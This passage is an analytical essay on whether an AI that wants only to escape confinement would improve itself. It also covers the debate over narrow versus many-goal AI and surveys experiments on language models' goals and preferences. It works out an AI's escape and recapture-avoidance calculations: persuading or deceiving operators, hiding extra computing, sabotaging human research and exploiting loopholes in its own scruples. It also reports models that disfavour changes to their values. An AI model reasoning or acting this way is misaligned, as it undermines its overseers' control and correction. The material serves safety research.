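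A simple goal may also be easier to pass on to a successor. If the machine's code contains a precise test for whether it has escaped, it can check that an improved version contains the same test. A machine that cared about human welfare would have far more to check, and so more reason not to improve itself. Fear of a disloyal successor might therefore restrain the machines that people would most like to see improve. This advantage largely disappears if the wish to escape came from training, because even a simple goal may be impossible to find in the weights.

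Improvement could also come in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems of roughly human ability might begin by building a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust. Small steps are safer only if the risk per step falls enough to offset the number of steps. Fifty upgrades that each have a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal leave it intact with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61, compared with 0.70 for one big upgrade with a 30 per cent risk.

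Keeping a backup may not help either. When a reader suggested that an AI could undo any change that went wrong, Salib replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goal. The original could test an altered copy before switching over, but a clever copy might hide its goal, much as the original hides things from its operators.

Some improvements seem to carry little of this risk. Commenters on Salib's forum post mentioned faster processors, better knowledge of the world, a built-in calculator, and temporary copies that the AI deletes once they finish a task. Salib agreed that some changes are safer, but thought they would probably add less ability, and that a very large increase in speed might itself alter an AI's priorities. He also noted that people would more easily notice an AI that had to build its own chip factory. These are fair points about a system that starts at the human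 level, but one that is already superintelligent might need only a little more speed.

Rivals could push an AI to risk improving itself even if it can't make the improvement safe. Conitzer uses a simple game to study how two companies or countries would decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each side gains 1 if it starts, and each process started does expected damage *r* to both sides. The table shows the payoffs to one side. In the last row, the two risks overlap completely, so a second process adds no expected damage.

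| Damage | Both start | Only this side starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks overlap | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

With *r* = 3/4, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. When the damage is 3/2, starting is always a mistake if the risks add up. If the risks overlap instead, a side should start only if it expects the other to. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light candles alone, but if one is going to, the other may as well enjoy some too.

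The same payoffs could apply to two AIs that each fear a stronger machine. Salib thinks AIs would handle the problem better than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something stronger. The comments on the post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* include some evidence for restraint, though it comes from a game. One reader recalled a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all with goals their makers hadn't intended, declined to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. Another reader answered that real AIs would face the same pressure as companies, since a rival's AI might go ahead anyway.

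A confined machine's most pressing rivals may be its own makers. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If the operators are six months from replacing the escape-only system, it may never get out if it declines to improve itself.

### Settling for good enough

A designer might hope to avoid all this with a satisficer, an agent that settles for a target level of expected utility, as Armstrong's nine-paperclip machine does. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which he posted in 2011, Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may not remain one. The rewrite would leave its knowledge and its final goal alone and change only its rule for choosing. Since a maximiser never passes up a better option, the satisficer's own utility function *U* gives

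E[*U* | a maximiser acts] ≥ E[*U* | a satisficer acts].

If a superintelligence finds it hard to make a good plan but easy to rewrite itself, the simplest way to reach its target may be to turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser do the planning.

A commenter supplied an example that Armstrong added to the post. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine. Before the toss, her expected totals are:

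- as a satisficer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximiser: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Only the rewrite meets her target, so she rewrites herself.

With a target of 8.5, she would not need the rewrite. She would have no reason against it either, so her choice would depend on how her program breaks ties. She could also do without the rewrite if she could commit in advance to refusing the nine, though she would then behave just as a maximiser would.

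Changing what she values blocks the argument more firmly. If a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, becoming a maximiser of her own utility still gets her only 8.5. If extra paperclips count against her, so that nine or ten score 1 and anything above ten scores 0, she has a reason not to become a machine that makes as many as it can. Armstrong replied that an agent with a ceiling on its utility is already a maximiser, but of a limited quantity. He was right about the terms, but such an agent can behave very differently from his satisficer. His satisficer would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten, while an agent that valued nothing beyond the ninth paperclip would see the gamble as almost worthless.

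Capping utility does little to a machine that wants only to escape once, because its utility can't go above 1 anyway. Its designers would have to make it content with some *probability* of being outside. Even then, it might leave its own code alone and build a helper that maximises that probability, which could keep working after the machine itself was satisfied.

### Improvement before and after escape

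Suppose an upgrade would raise the value of the escape-only system's prospects from *v* to *w*, but has a probability *d* of changing its goal, in which case it never gets what it now wants. The upgrade is worth making if (1 − *d*) × *w* is greater than *v*, that is, if *d* is less than 1 − *v*/*w*.

| Situation | Without upgrade | With successful upgrade | Largest acceptable risk to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
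| Confined, relying on persuasion | 0.7 chance of escape | 0.95 | 26% |
| Confined, almost sure it can leave | 0.99 chance of escape | 0.999 | 0.9% |
| Outside, wants to last a century | 0.37 chance of lasting | 0.99 | 63% |
| Outside, wants to stay out as long as possible | 100 years on average | 10,000 years | 99% |

A system that can already talk its way out has almost nothing to gain from making itself more capable, so even a slight doubt that its successor would share its goal should deter it. It would also have to hide the extra computing from its operators. A system that has escaped but fears recapture has much more to gain, and Salib's warning might not stop it from improving itself, even if he is right about how hard alignment is.

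The machine that wants to stay out as long as possible would accept some very risky upgrades. Suppose each upgrade has an even chance of destroying its goal but otherwise makes its average time outside ten times longer. Every upgrade multiplies the expected time by five, so the machine accepts them all, and after ten of them the chance that it still wants to be outside is 1 in 1,024. People would then very probably face a far more capable machine that wanted something else. The machine would prefer a safer method if it had time to find one, which it might not if its pursuers were close behind. With a 1 per cent yearly risk of recapture, it should wait a year to cut the danger to its goal from 50 to 40 per cent, since 0.99 × 0.6 is well above 0.5.

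A machine that wanted only to escape once would have no use for more intelligence afterward, except to correct an escape that had failed. A sea squirt discards part of its brain to save energy, but this machine would have no reason to do the same unless its designers had included a penalty for using resources.

Settling for "good enough" would restrain the system only while it could meet its target. A confined satisficer that wanted at least a 0.6 chance of escape would have no reason to change itself if persuasion gave it a 0.7 chance. If its operators tightened security and cut that chance to 0.2, a risky upgrade or a rewrite as a maximiser could become its best way of reaching the target. After escaping, a satisficer content with an average of 100 years of freedom could stay as it was if its yearly risk of losing that freedom was 1 per cent. If a search doubled the risk, the average would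 fall to 50 years, and the system would have a reason to become more capable.

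## The dispute over whether trivial goals are a realistic danger

The thought experiment assumes a system that wants only to escape, but a real machine would have to get that goal from somewhere. Many people who accept that such a mind could exist doubt that anyone will ever build one. A machine could end up acting on a trivial goal in three ways: its designers could specify the goal, training could produce it by accident, or the machine could have many goals and spend nearly all its effort on a trivial one.

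### Designed goals and accidental ones

In *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant says that the story would hold if somebody built a paperclip maximiser, but that nobody will. The participant worries that people who rightly dismiss the example may also dismiss the risks of AI altogether. Another asks whether this rules out only paperclips or also goals such as collecting stamps or generating images. Companies do want machines that generate images, and a security company might likewise want a program that is very good at getting out of locked-down computers.

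Such a company would want reports it could sell, though, and would gain nothing from a machine that cared about escape for its own sake. With present methods, it also couldn't write a goal directly into the network. It could only reward the network for getting out and hope that it learned what the company intended. Training can therefore produce a different goal from the one the designers chose.

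Yudkowsky has said that he meant the paperclip story to be about accidents of this kind. According to a comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, people who predict a "paperclip maximizer" don't necessarily expect an AI to want anything as simple or stupid as paperclips, but they do expect it to maximise some goal that isn't very close to what people prefer.

A wish to escape could also arise by accident. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of tasks inside sealed test computers, and reaching an outside computer often helps the model finish them. The model might come to value outside access for its own sake, much as Salib's imagined AI came to value bending wire. Nobody knows how likely this is.

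A machine with many goals could look as if it wanted only to escape, even if it placed no final value on escape. While it was confined, getting out would help it achieve nearly all of its goals, so it would put most of its effort into escaping. Its other goals would become apparent only after it got out.

### Amodei on single-minded machines

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the single-minded machine is a poor picture of real AI in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He published it on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

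Amodei criticises an argument based on how companies train AI models on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. According to the argument, gaining power helps with all of these tasks, so a model learns to seek power in general and keeps doing so in the real world. Amodei replies that its proponents treat a vague argument about incentives as a proof. He says one of its hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

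According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more complicated than that. In pre-training, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from human work. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model needn't work out every step from the desired result. For example, a model that books flights might be able to see that controlling the airline would guarantee a seat, but still compare fares because training taught it to book flights that way.

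Amodei still considers AI dangerous. He thinks models will develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be both persistent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat everyone else to win. Only the last of these looks much like a trivial goal, and a model that wanted to avenge animals would have a moral goal, however monstrous. If Amodei is right, finding the paperclip example absurd is not a good reason to stop worrying about AI.

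His description covers present models, and he states the part about later training only as a belief held by people in the field. He and his critics both expect models to act more coherently as they take on longer tasks, and his critics think this coherence will eventually make the variety of motives unimportant.

### Whether the number of goals matters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, answered Amodei by reposting Yudkowsky's explanation of the paperclip maximiser. The blogger thezvi quotes the explanation in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky says writers discuss a superintelligence with one goal because the mechanics are easier to explain. He says one that wanted both paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would give "exactly the same results".

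For Yudkowsky, the important claim is that none of the machine's goals is a future full of happy beings who care about one another. He thinks a hundred goals that nobody controlled would be almost as certain to leave this out as one, just as a hundred monkeys at typewriters are, for practical purposes, no more likely than one monkey to produce Shakespeare.

Amodei's charge of a hidden assumption doesn't fit *If Anyone Builds It*, whose superintelligence has perhaps millions of preferences. Thezvi calls Amodei's description a straw man and adds that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as a narrow one. This is right in the sense that, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, we can treat any agent with suitably consistent preferences as maximising a single utility function, however many things go into it. But whether that function favours one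 thing or a mix depends on how much the agent values each further unit of the things it wants.

### Dividing a million units

Suppose an agent values each staple at 3 and each paperclip at 2, and both take the same materials to make. It will make only staples, because the materials for a paperclip could make a more valuable staple. Similarly, in *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes the usual paperclip maximiser's utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long they last, so the billionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first.

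Many goals aren't like this. Someone who needs a drink of water doesn't want a lake. Let an agent divide 1,000,000 units of resources between two goals, giving *x* units to one and *y* to the other, so as to maximise

*x* + 1000(1 − e^(−*y*/10)).

Each unit given to the first goal adds 1 to its value, while the value of the second goal levels off and never exceeds 1,000. The agent should keep giving units to the second goal as long as the next one adds more than 1. After *y* units, the next adds about 100e^(−*y*/10), which starts at 100 and falls to 1 when *y* = 10 × ln 100, or about 46. The agent therefore gives 46 units to the second goal and the other 999,954 to the first, so anyone watching would think it had only one goal.

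Caring more about the second goal or adding more goals hardly changes this. If the second goal's ceiling were 10,000 instead of 1,000, it would get about 69 units. With one goal that grows steadily and 99 that level off like the second, the 99 together get about 4,560 units, and the steadily growing goal still gets more than 99.5 per cent of the total. Yudkowsky's claim holds up well in these cases.

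It fails for an agent that maximises ln *x* + ln *y*. More of either goal always adds value, but each further unit adds less than the one before, and this decline follows the same pattern for both goals. The next unit adds about 1/*x* for one goal and 1/*y* for the other, so the agent does best when *x* and *y* are equal. Each goal then gets 500,000 units, which is clearly not how an agent with a single goal would behave. With a hundred such goals, each would get 10,000.

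Whether one goal dominates depends on whether it still gains from extra resources after the gains to the others have levelled off, not on how many goals there are. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky expects such a goal because he thinks a utility function that covers the whole world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. If training produced a hundred uncontrolled goals, at least one would probably always benefit from a little more energy.

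More goals would then make single-minded behaviour more likely. If each of a hundred goals independently had a 5 per cent chance of never levelling off, the chance that at least one never did would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. But goals that a model learned from people might not be independent, and most things people want do level off.

Yudkowsky also makes an economic argument related to escape. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that ran away into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. A harmless escape-only system might well exist, but companies would go on to train AI that worked harder on difficult problems, because that is what they can sell. This makes a driven AI more likely, but it doesn't determine what the AI would be driven to do.

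A wish to escape could be either kind of goal. A machine that wanted to get out once would turn to its other goals after it succeeded. But a wish to stay outside for as many years as possible can never be fully satisfied, and could come to dominate the machine's many other goals.

### Whether 46 units could be enough

The small share looks less bleak if the second goal is people's welfare. If the million units were the Sun's whole output, 46 of them would be about 100,000 times what the Earth receives. Yudkowsky himself calculates in *The Sun is big* that keeping everyone's body running, at 100 watts per person, would take 800 gigawatts, only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

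People could therefore do very well on a share too small for an observer to notice. Yudkowsky's example of the billionaire who won't hand over $77 isn't meant to deny this. He agrees that the man could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but says that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. A machine that truly wanted people to flourish could spare that share.

A faint wish might not be enough, however.

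| What the agent maximises | Units for *x* | Units for people (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + 1000(1 − e^(−*y*/10)) | 999,954 | 46 |
| *x* + 5(1 − e^(−*y*/10)) | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| ln *x* + ln *y* | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| ln *x* + 0.001 ln *y* | 999,001 | 999 |

In the second row, the agent cares about people but gives them nothing, because the first unit would add only about 0.5 if it went to them and 1 if it went to *x*. In the last row, the agent gives people only a thousandth of the weight it gives its other goal, yet they get 999 units, because the first few units for them are worth so much. Someone who hopes that a superintelligence will be slightly kind therefore needs to know which of these kinds of slight kindness it would have.

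The calculation also assumes that the two goals compete only for resources, but pursuing *x* might damage the Earth, and avoiding the damage might slow the machine down. In the first row, people's welfare is worth 990 to the machine once they have their 46 units, so it gains 944 by looking after them. If protecting the Earth meant giving up more than 944 units of *x* (less than a tenth of one per cent of what it has), it would do better to let people die.

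The outcome also depends on what the machine means by welfare. If training left it wanting smiling faces or large numbers of living bodies, 46 units would be enough to produce a great many of those without making anyone's life good. Even a machine with a sound idea of welfare might meet all of people's needs without giving them a say in anything.

All this matters only if people's welfare is among the superintelligence's goals, which Yudkowsky thinks almost impossible without deliberate control. Suppose it had a hundred independent goals. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being people's welfare, the chance that at least one was would be about one in 10,000. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would be 99.4 per cent. Amodei's account suggests that the chance is fairly high, since models learn from people. Yudkowsky answers that learning from human text could make human values far more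 likely but still unlikely. Monkeys that typed letters in the patterns of ordinary English would have a much better chance of producing Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but they would still fail. The analogy explains how he could be right, but it gives no estimate of how much training raises the chance.

### Ruthlessness and imitation

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, bases his argument about the danger on how an AI finds its actions. Unless researchers invent techniques that don't yet exist, he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies.

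He agrees that this is an oddly specific thing to expect, but he expects it because an AI able to run innovative companies for years, or to found new sciences, couldn't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work, and he thinks only two explanations are any good in practice.

One is consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that will bring about the outcomes it wants. The small planning program that chose between persuasion and a software flaw works this way. Byrnes says such programs turn innocent objectives into ruthless ones. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to maximise the probability that she is happy, which might be highest if the machine drugged her by force.

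The other explanation is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes thinks large language models get nearly all their abilities this way. The people they imitate aren't ruthless, so he doesn't expect today's models to be ruthless by default either.

Byrnes worries about a different design, which he calls "brain-like" AI, that would learn from rewards and plan using a model of the world. He says that expecting language models to resemble it because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. He expects ruthlessness whichever way language models develop. If they go on relying on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people already know, and researchers will build superintelligence some other way. If someone does find a way to take them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it would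 require the full power of consequentialism.

This means that no amount of good behaviour by today's models could be strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction. He does have other evidence for it, from older programs that learned by reward and often exploited loopholes in their objectives. But people are also consequentialists at least some of the time, and Byrnes accepts that evolution made them less ruthless by giving them social instincts. Consequentialism and kindness can therefore go together, though he thinks nobody yet knows how to build an AI that combines them.

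A reader objected that companies now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that a model that began by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it became a better planner. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences as humanity has, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to choose ideas by their consequences, and that the influence of the original human writing would fade over the centuries. The reader answered that humanity built its sciences while keeping its social instincts, and asked why a model couldn't learn to imitate that process too.

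The first of Byrnes's two possibilities has since come to look less likely. Amodei wrote in January that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and AI has since solved some famous ones. Proofs are an easier target than a new science, because a computer can check them. But if reinforcement learning made these results possible, Byrnes would have reason to worry about language models as well as their successors.

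His argument doesn't depend on the goal being trivial. The goal in his example, a happy human, is a good one, and the harm comes from how the machine pursues it. The argument therefore gives some reason to fear a superintelligence with almost any goal, but little reason to think the goal will be trivial.

### Strange motives and safe behaviour

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that training may give AI very strange motives, but argues that this needn't be fatal. He is responding to the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It* that training will produce a tangle of inhuman drives. These drives would lead to good behaviour in training, but to catastrophe in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar situation.

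Carlsmith agrees that strange drives would be dangerous in a machine that pursued long-term results as hard as it could, and that even slightly flawed human motives might be. But he doesn't think people need to build one. He thinks they need AI that follows instructions safely, and that the motives that matter most for this make it refuse to go rogue. These motives are about the machine's own actions, whatever the results. They needn't resemble human conscience, so long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the machine actually gets a chance to do something dangerous.

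Suppose the planning program still wants to be outside, but training has also made it reject any plan that involves lying to an operator or breaking into software. Its reason for rejecting lies might be one that no person would recognise. It would still rule out lying to the operator, which would work with probability 0.7, and exploiting the software flaw. The program may be left with asking politely to be released, which might work one time in fifty. Its operators would be much safer even though its goal is just as trivial as before.

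Carlsmith acknowledges a familiar problem with this approach: the machine may look for the closest plan that its scruples still allow. For example, it could truthfully tell the operators that a faster network connection would help with their work, when the connection would also give it a 0.3 chance of getting out. It could do this without lying or breaking into anything. If it cares about results at all, it will prefer this plan to a polite request, and its designers would have had to foresee the possibility.

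Carlsmith also admits that inhuman motives make it harder to predict what a machine will do in a new situation. He compares such machines to image-recognition programs, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though certain altered pictures fool them and wouldn't fool a person. This is encouraging for ordinary errors, but less so where a single failure could be disastrous. If a model refused 9,999 of every 10,000 dangerous opportunities, and each refusal was independent of the others, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a failure. Operators might catch a failure in time, but Carlsmith needs the refusals to hold up well the first time it really matters.

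Carlsmith doesn't recommend the experiment. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it would work, but thinks relying on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AI from seeking power would be extremely dangerous. If people have to try it with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to some other arrangement.

### What a thought experiment can show

Erik Larson argues in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, that thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears.

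Larson begins with older examples. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that pushed on other parts, with nothing to explain a perception. At sixteen, Albert Einstein tried to picture what he would see if he kept pace with a ray of light, and this eventually led him to the theory of special relativity. Others could test that theory by measurement, but Leibniz's argument still depends on whether the reader feels that moving parts could never explain a perception.

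The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence with a goal that never levels off and no other concerns. The way such a system would divide its resources follows by arithmetic, whatever anyone's intuitions are. But the story is not evidence that a real AI would have such a goal, and a reader who finds that likely because the story is vivid has made the mistake that Larson's essay warns about. The escape-only system may mislead people more easily than the paperclip maximiser does, because people know what it is like to want to get out of somewhere.

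A critic who wanted to discredit the argument, and not just careless readers of it, would have to identify a step that rests on intuition alone. Two candidates are Yudkowsky's view that uncontrolled goals would almost never include concern for people, and Byrnes's view that we should expect ruthlessness unless somebody prevents it. Both have reasons for these views, but neither has measured anything that settles the matter.

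### The evidence each side would need

Someone who expects a machine with many goals to act as if it had one would need to show that training produces at least one goal that never levels off, and that this goal governs what the machine does in most situations. In a thread on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, one participant distinguishes a system that pursues a fixed goal everywhere from one that can pursue goals well but whose goals depend on the situation. High ability seems to require only the second kind, which is much less obviously dangerous. The reply is that such a system is unstable, because there is at least some pressure towards a fixed goal both in training and in use. This would be worrying only if the pressure were stronger than whatever keeps the system's goals tied to its current task.

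Amodei would need to show that humanlike motives survive as models become more capable and companies train them more heavily by reward. Thezvi expects psychological complexity to disappear once a machine no longer has the limitations that make that complexity useful. If the motives survive, they would also have to include enough concern for people, or enough reluctance to harm them, to outweigh the model's other wants when they conflict. Evidence from models that can't yet overpower anyone can only partly support this.

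The two sides also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Thezvi quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who accuses AI companies of reversing the burden of proof. He says they should have to show that their work won't destroy the world, but instead they ask critics for definitive proof that it will. Amodei says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs itself, but he wants stronger evidence before governments impose strict rules on everyone else. He would start with laws that make companies disclose what they find.

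## What present AI systems show about their goals

Experiments on present language models can provide some of the evidence that Amodei and his critics ask for. Researchers can give a model a task and see whether it sticks to it, ask it to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, or give it a chance to cheat. None of these models is a superintelligence, and nobody trained any of them to want only to escape. But they already plan, state preferences and break rules, so the experiments can partly test claims about how ability and goals are related.

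### A goal in a maze

Reaching a place is about the simplest goal to test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, square mazes written out as text, from 7 to 15 cells across. The model could see the whole maze and had to reach a marked square one step at a time. They compared its moves with the best possible ones over 3,000 runs, with ten attempts at each of ten mazes for every combination of five sizes and six wall densities.

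About 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and about 79 per cent in the largest. A wrong move could mean that the model had stopped pursuing its goal, or only that the maze was too hard. So Arghal and colleagues changed the mazes without changing their difficulty, by rotating them, reflecting them, or swapping the start with the finish. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The swap is a little like replacing *u* with −*u* in the planning program, because it reverses the journey. The model did about equally well in both directions with the same weights. This fits the orthogonality thesis, but it is only weak evidence because the two goals were so similar.

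A useless key affected the model's behaviour more. In some mazes the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally good routes, one of which passed a key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71.4 per cent against 75.5). Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

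The model's instructions gave it one goal, and its training seems to have added a weak tendency to pursue something else. A tendency to pursue keys is harmless, but an accidental goal of reaching external computers could arise in much the same way.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe identified 70 to 76 per cent of the squares correctly. The reconstructions were imprecise, but on average they placed the model and its goal less than two squares from their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58 per cent were right in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes therefore look like the result of pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. The evidence that the model uses this map is weaker, because altering the activity in a single layer of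 the network didn't change its moves.

The probes showed little sign of long plans. Once the model had finished reasoning, the best probe identified its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time. Probes identified the next five moves in the right order at most about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model could have plans in a form that the probes can't read, but these results fall far short of showing a machine that weighs its risk of recapture over the next century.

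### Preferences that hold together

The model in the maze got its goal from its instructions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also have preferences of their own. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model might favour whichever came first. Then they looked for a utility function that would explain the answers.

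A model that answered at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to following the expected-utility rule, under which a gamble is worth the average of what its outcomes are worth to the model. In more than 60 per cent of their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most.

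Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which each starting position led to a good or bad ending with stated probabilities. For example, one position might have a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and another 20 per cent. Larger models were more likely to value a starting position according to its chance of leading to the good ending. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities, which is roughly what one would expect if the models were using their knowledge of the world to decide what is useful.

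So the larger models' answers look more like those of the agents in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They don't look like those of an agent with one goal. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of something, such as the number of lives saved in a country, they could often fit a model's answers very well with a curve of the form

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the quantity and *a* and *b* are constants. An agent that adds up such curves divides its resources instead of putting nearly everything into one goal. If *a* is four times as large for one good as for another, and both cost the same, it gives them 80 and 20 per cent. This is some support for Amodei's picture of models with many motives that all count. It's limited support, because the curves describe answers to questions over a limited range of quantities, and a single other goal that never levelled off could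 still take almost everything.

The more capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models learned from much the same text, which would explain the similarity without assuming that intelligence leads all minds to the same values. The shared values were not always good. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. This similarity between models counts against the idea that any goal is as likely as any other in the models that companies build. It doesn't refute the claim that other goals are possible, since training on different text might produce different values.

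The findings on power don't fit neatly with a simple reading of instrumental convergence. Models' answers moderately favored outcomes that gave AIs power without coercion, regardless of model size. Larger models' answers increasingly opposed outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, although those of a few capable models did not. If more capable models were already working out that power serves their goals, we might expect the opposite trend. But developers train their models to give agreeable answers, and a model that opposed coercion only in its answers would produce the same data.

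### Failures without a purpose

A machine that has the wrong goal and pursues it well should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors come entirely from variance.

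Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their failures became. Harder questions take more reasoning, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, with hardly any difference in accuracy. Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time to a safety question about disconnection, which would be unexpected from a machine with a settled wish to survive.

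Size had a less regular effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, their failures became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.20 is from variance, and a large model has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is from variance. Incoherence has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, although variance has fallen, because the systematic error has fallen much further, from 0.20 to 0.02.

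Hägele and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned the destination faster than they learned to move towards it steadily.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the growing consistency that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because the two methods measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues pooled many one-letter answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging answers reduces variance in proportion to the number averaged, so averaging 32 answers leaves one thirty-second of the variance. A model could therefore have steady preferences on average and still behave erratically on a long task. Escaping is a long task with many steps that can't be undone, so a model that consistently prefers to escape can't average 32 attempts and might be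 too erratic to succeed.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems a fair reading for present models. But they chose tasks with known right answers, and they believe the models were trained to give those answers. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting error could come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. The accidental paperclip maximiser is such a case, so their experiments don't rule it out.

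### Whether models guard their values

An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their models showed signs of this. They took a pair of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which the model would rank them in reverse, and asked how much it liked that future. Suppose a model strongly prefers being outside to being inside and slightly prefers parrots to cats. If it protects its values, it should dislike the prospect of coming to prefer being inside, and mind much less about coming to prefer cats.

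The more strongly a model held a preference, the less it tended to like a change that would reverse it, and larger models showed more of this pattern. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes. A model can rate a future poorly without doing anything to prevent it.

The result also has at least three possible explanations. A model might object to a change because it would lead to outcomes the model now considers worse, as the theory of goal preservation predicts. It might want to keep its values for their own sake, which would be a final goal about its own goals. Or it might answer as people generally would if somebody proposed to rewrite their deepest convictions, since it learned from human writing. An experimenter could help separate these explanations by describing a change that would never affect anything the model did, because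 a model that protected its values only as a means to other ends would have no reason to object.

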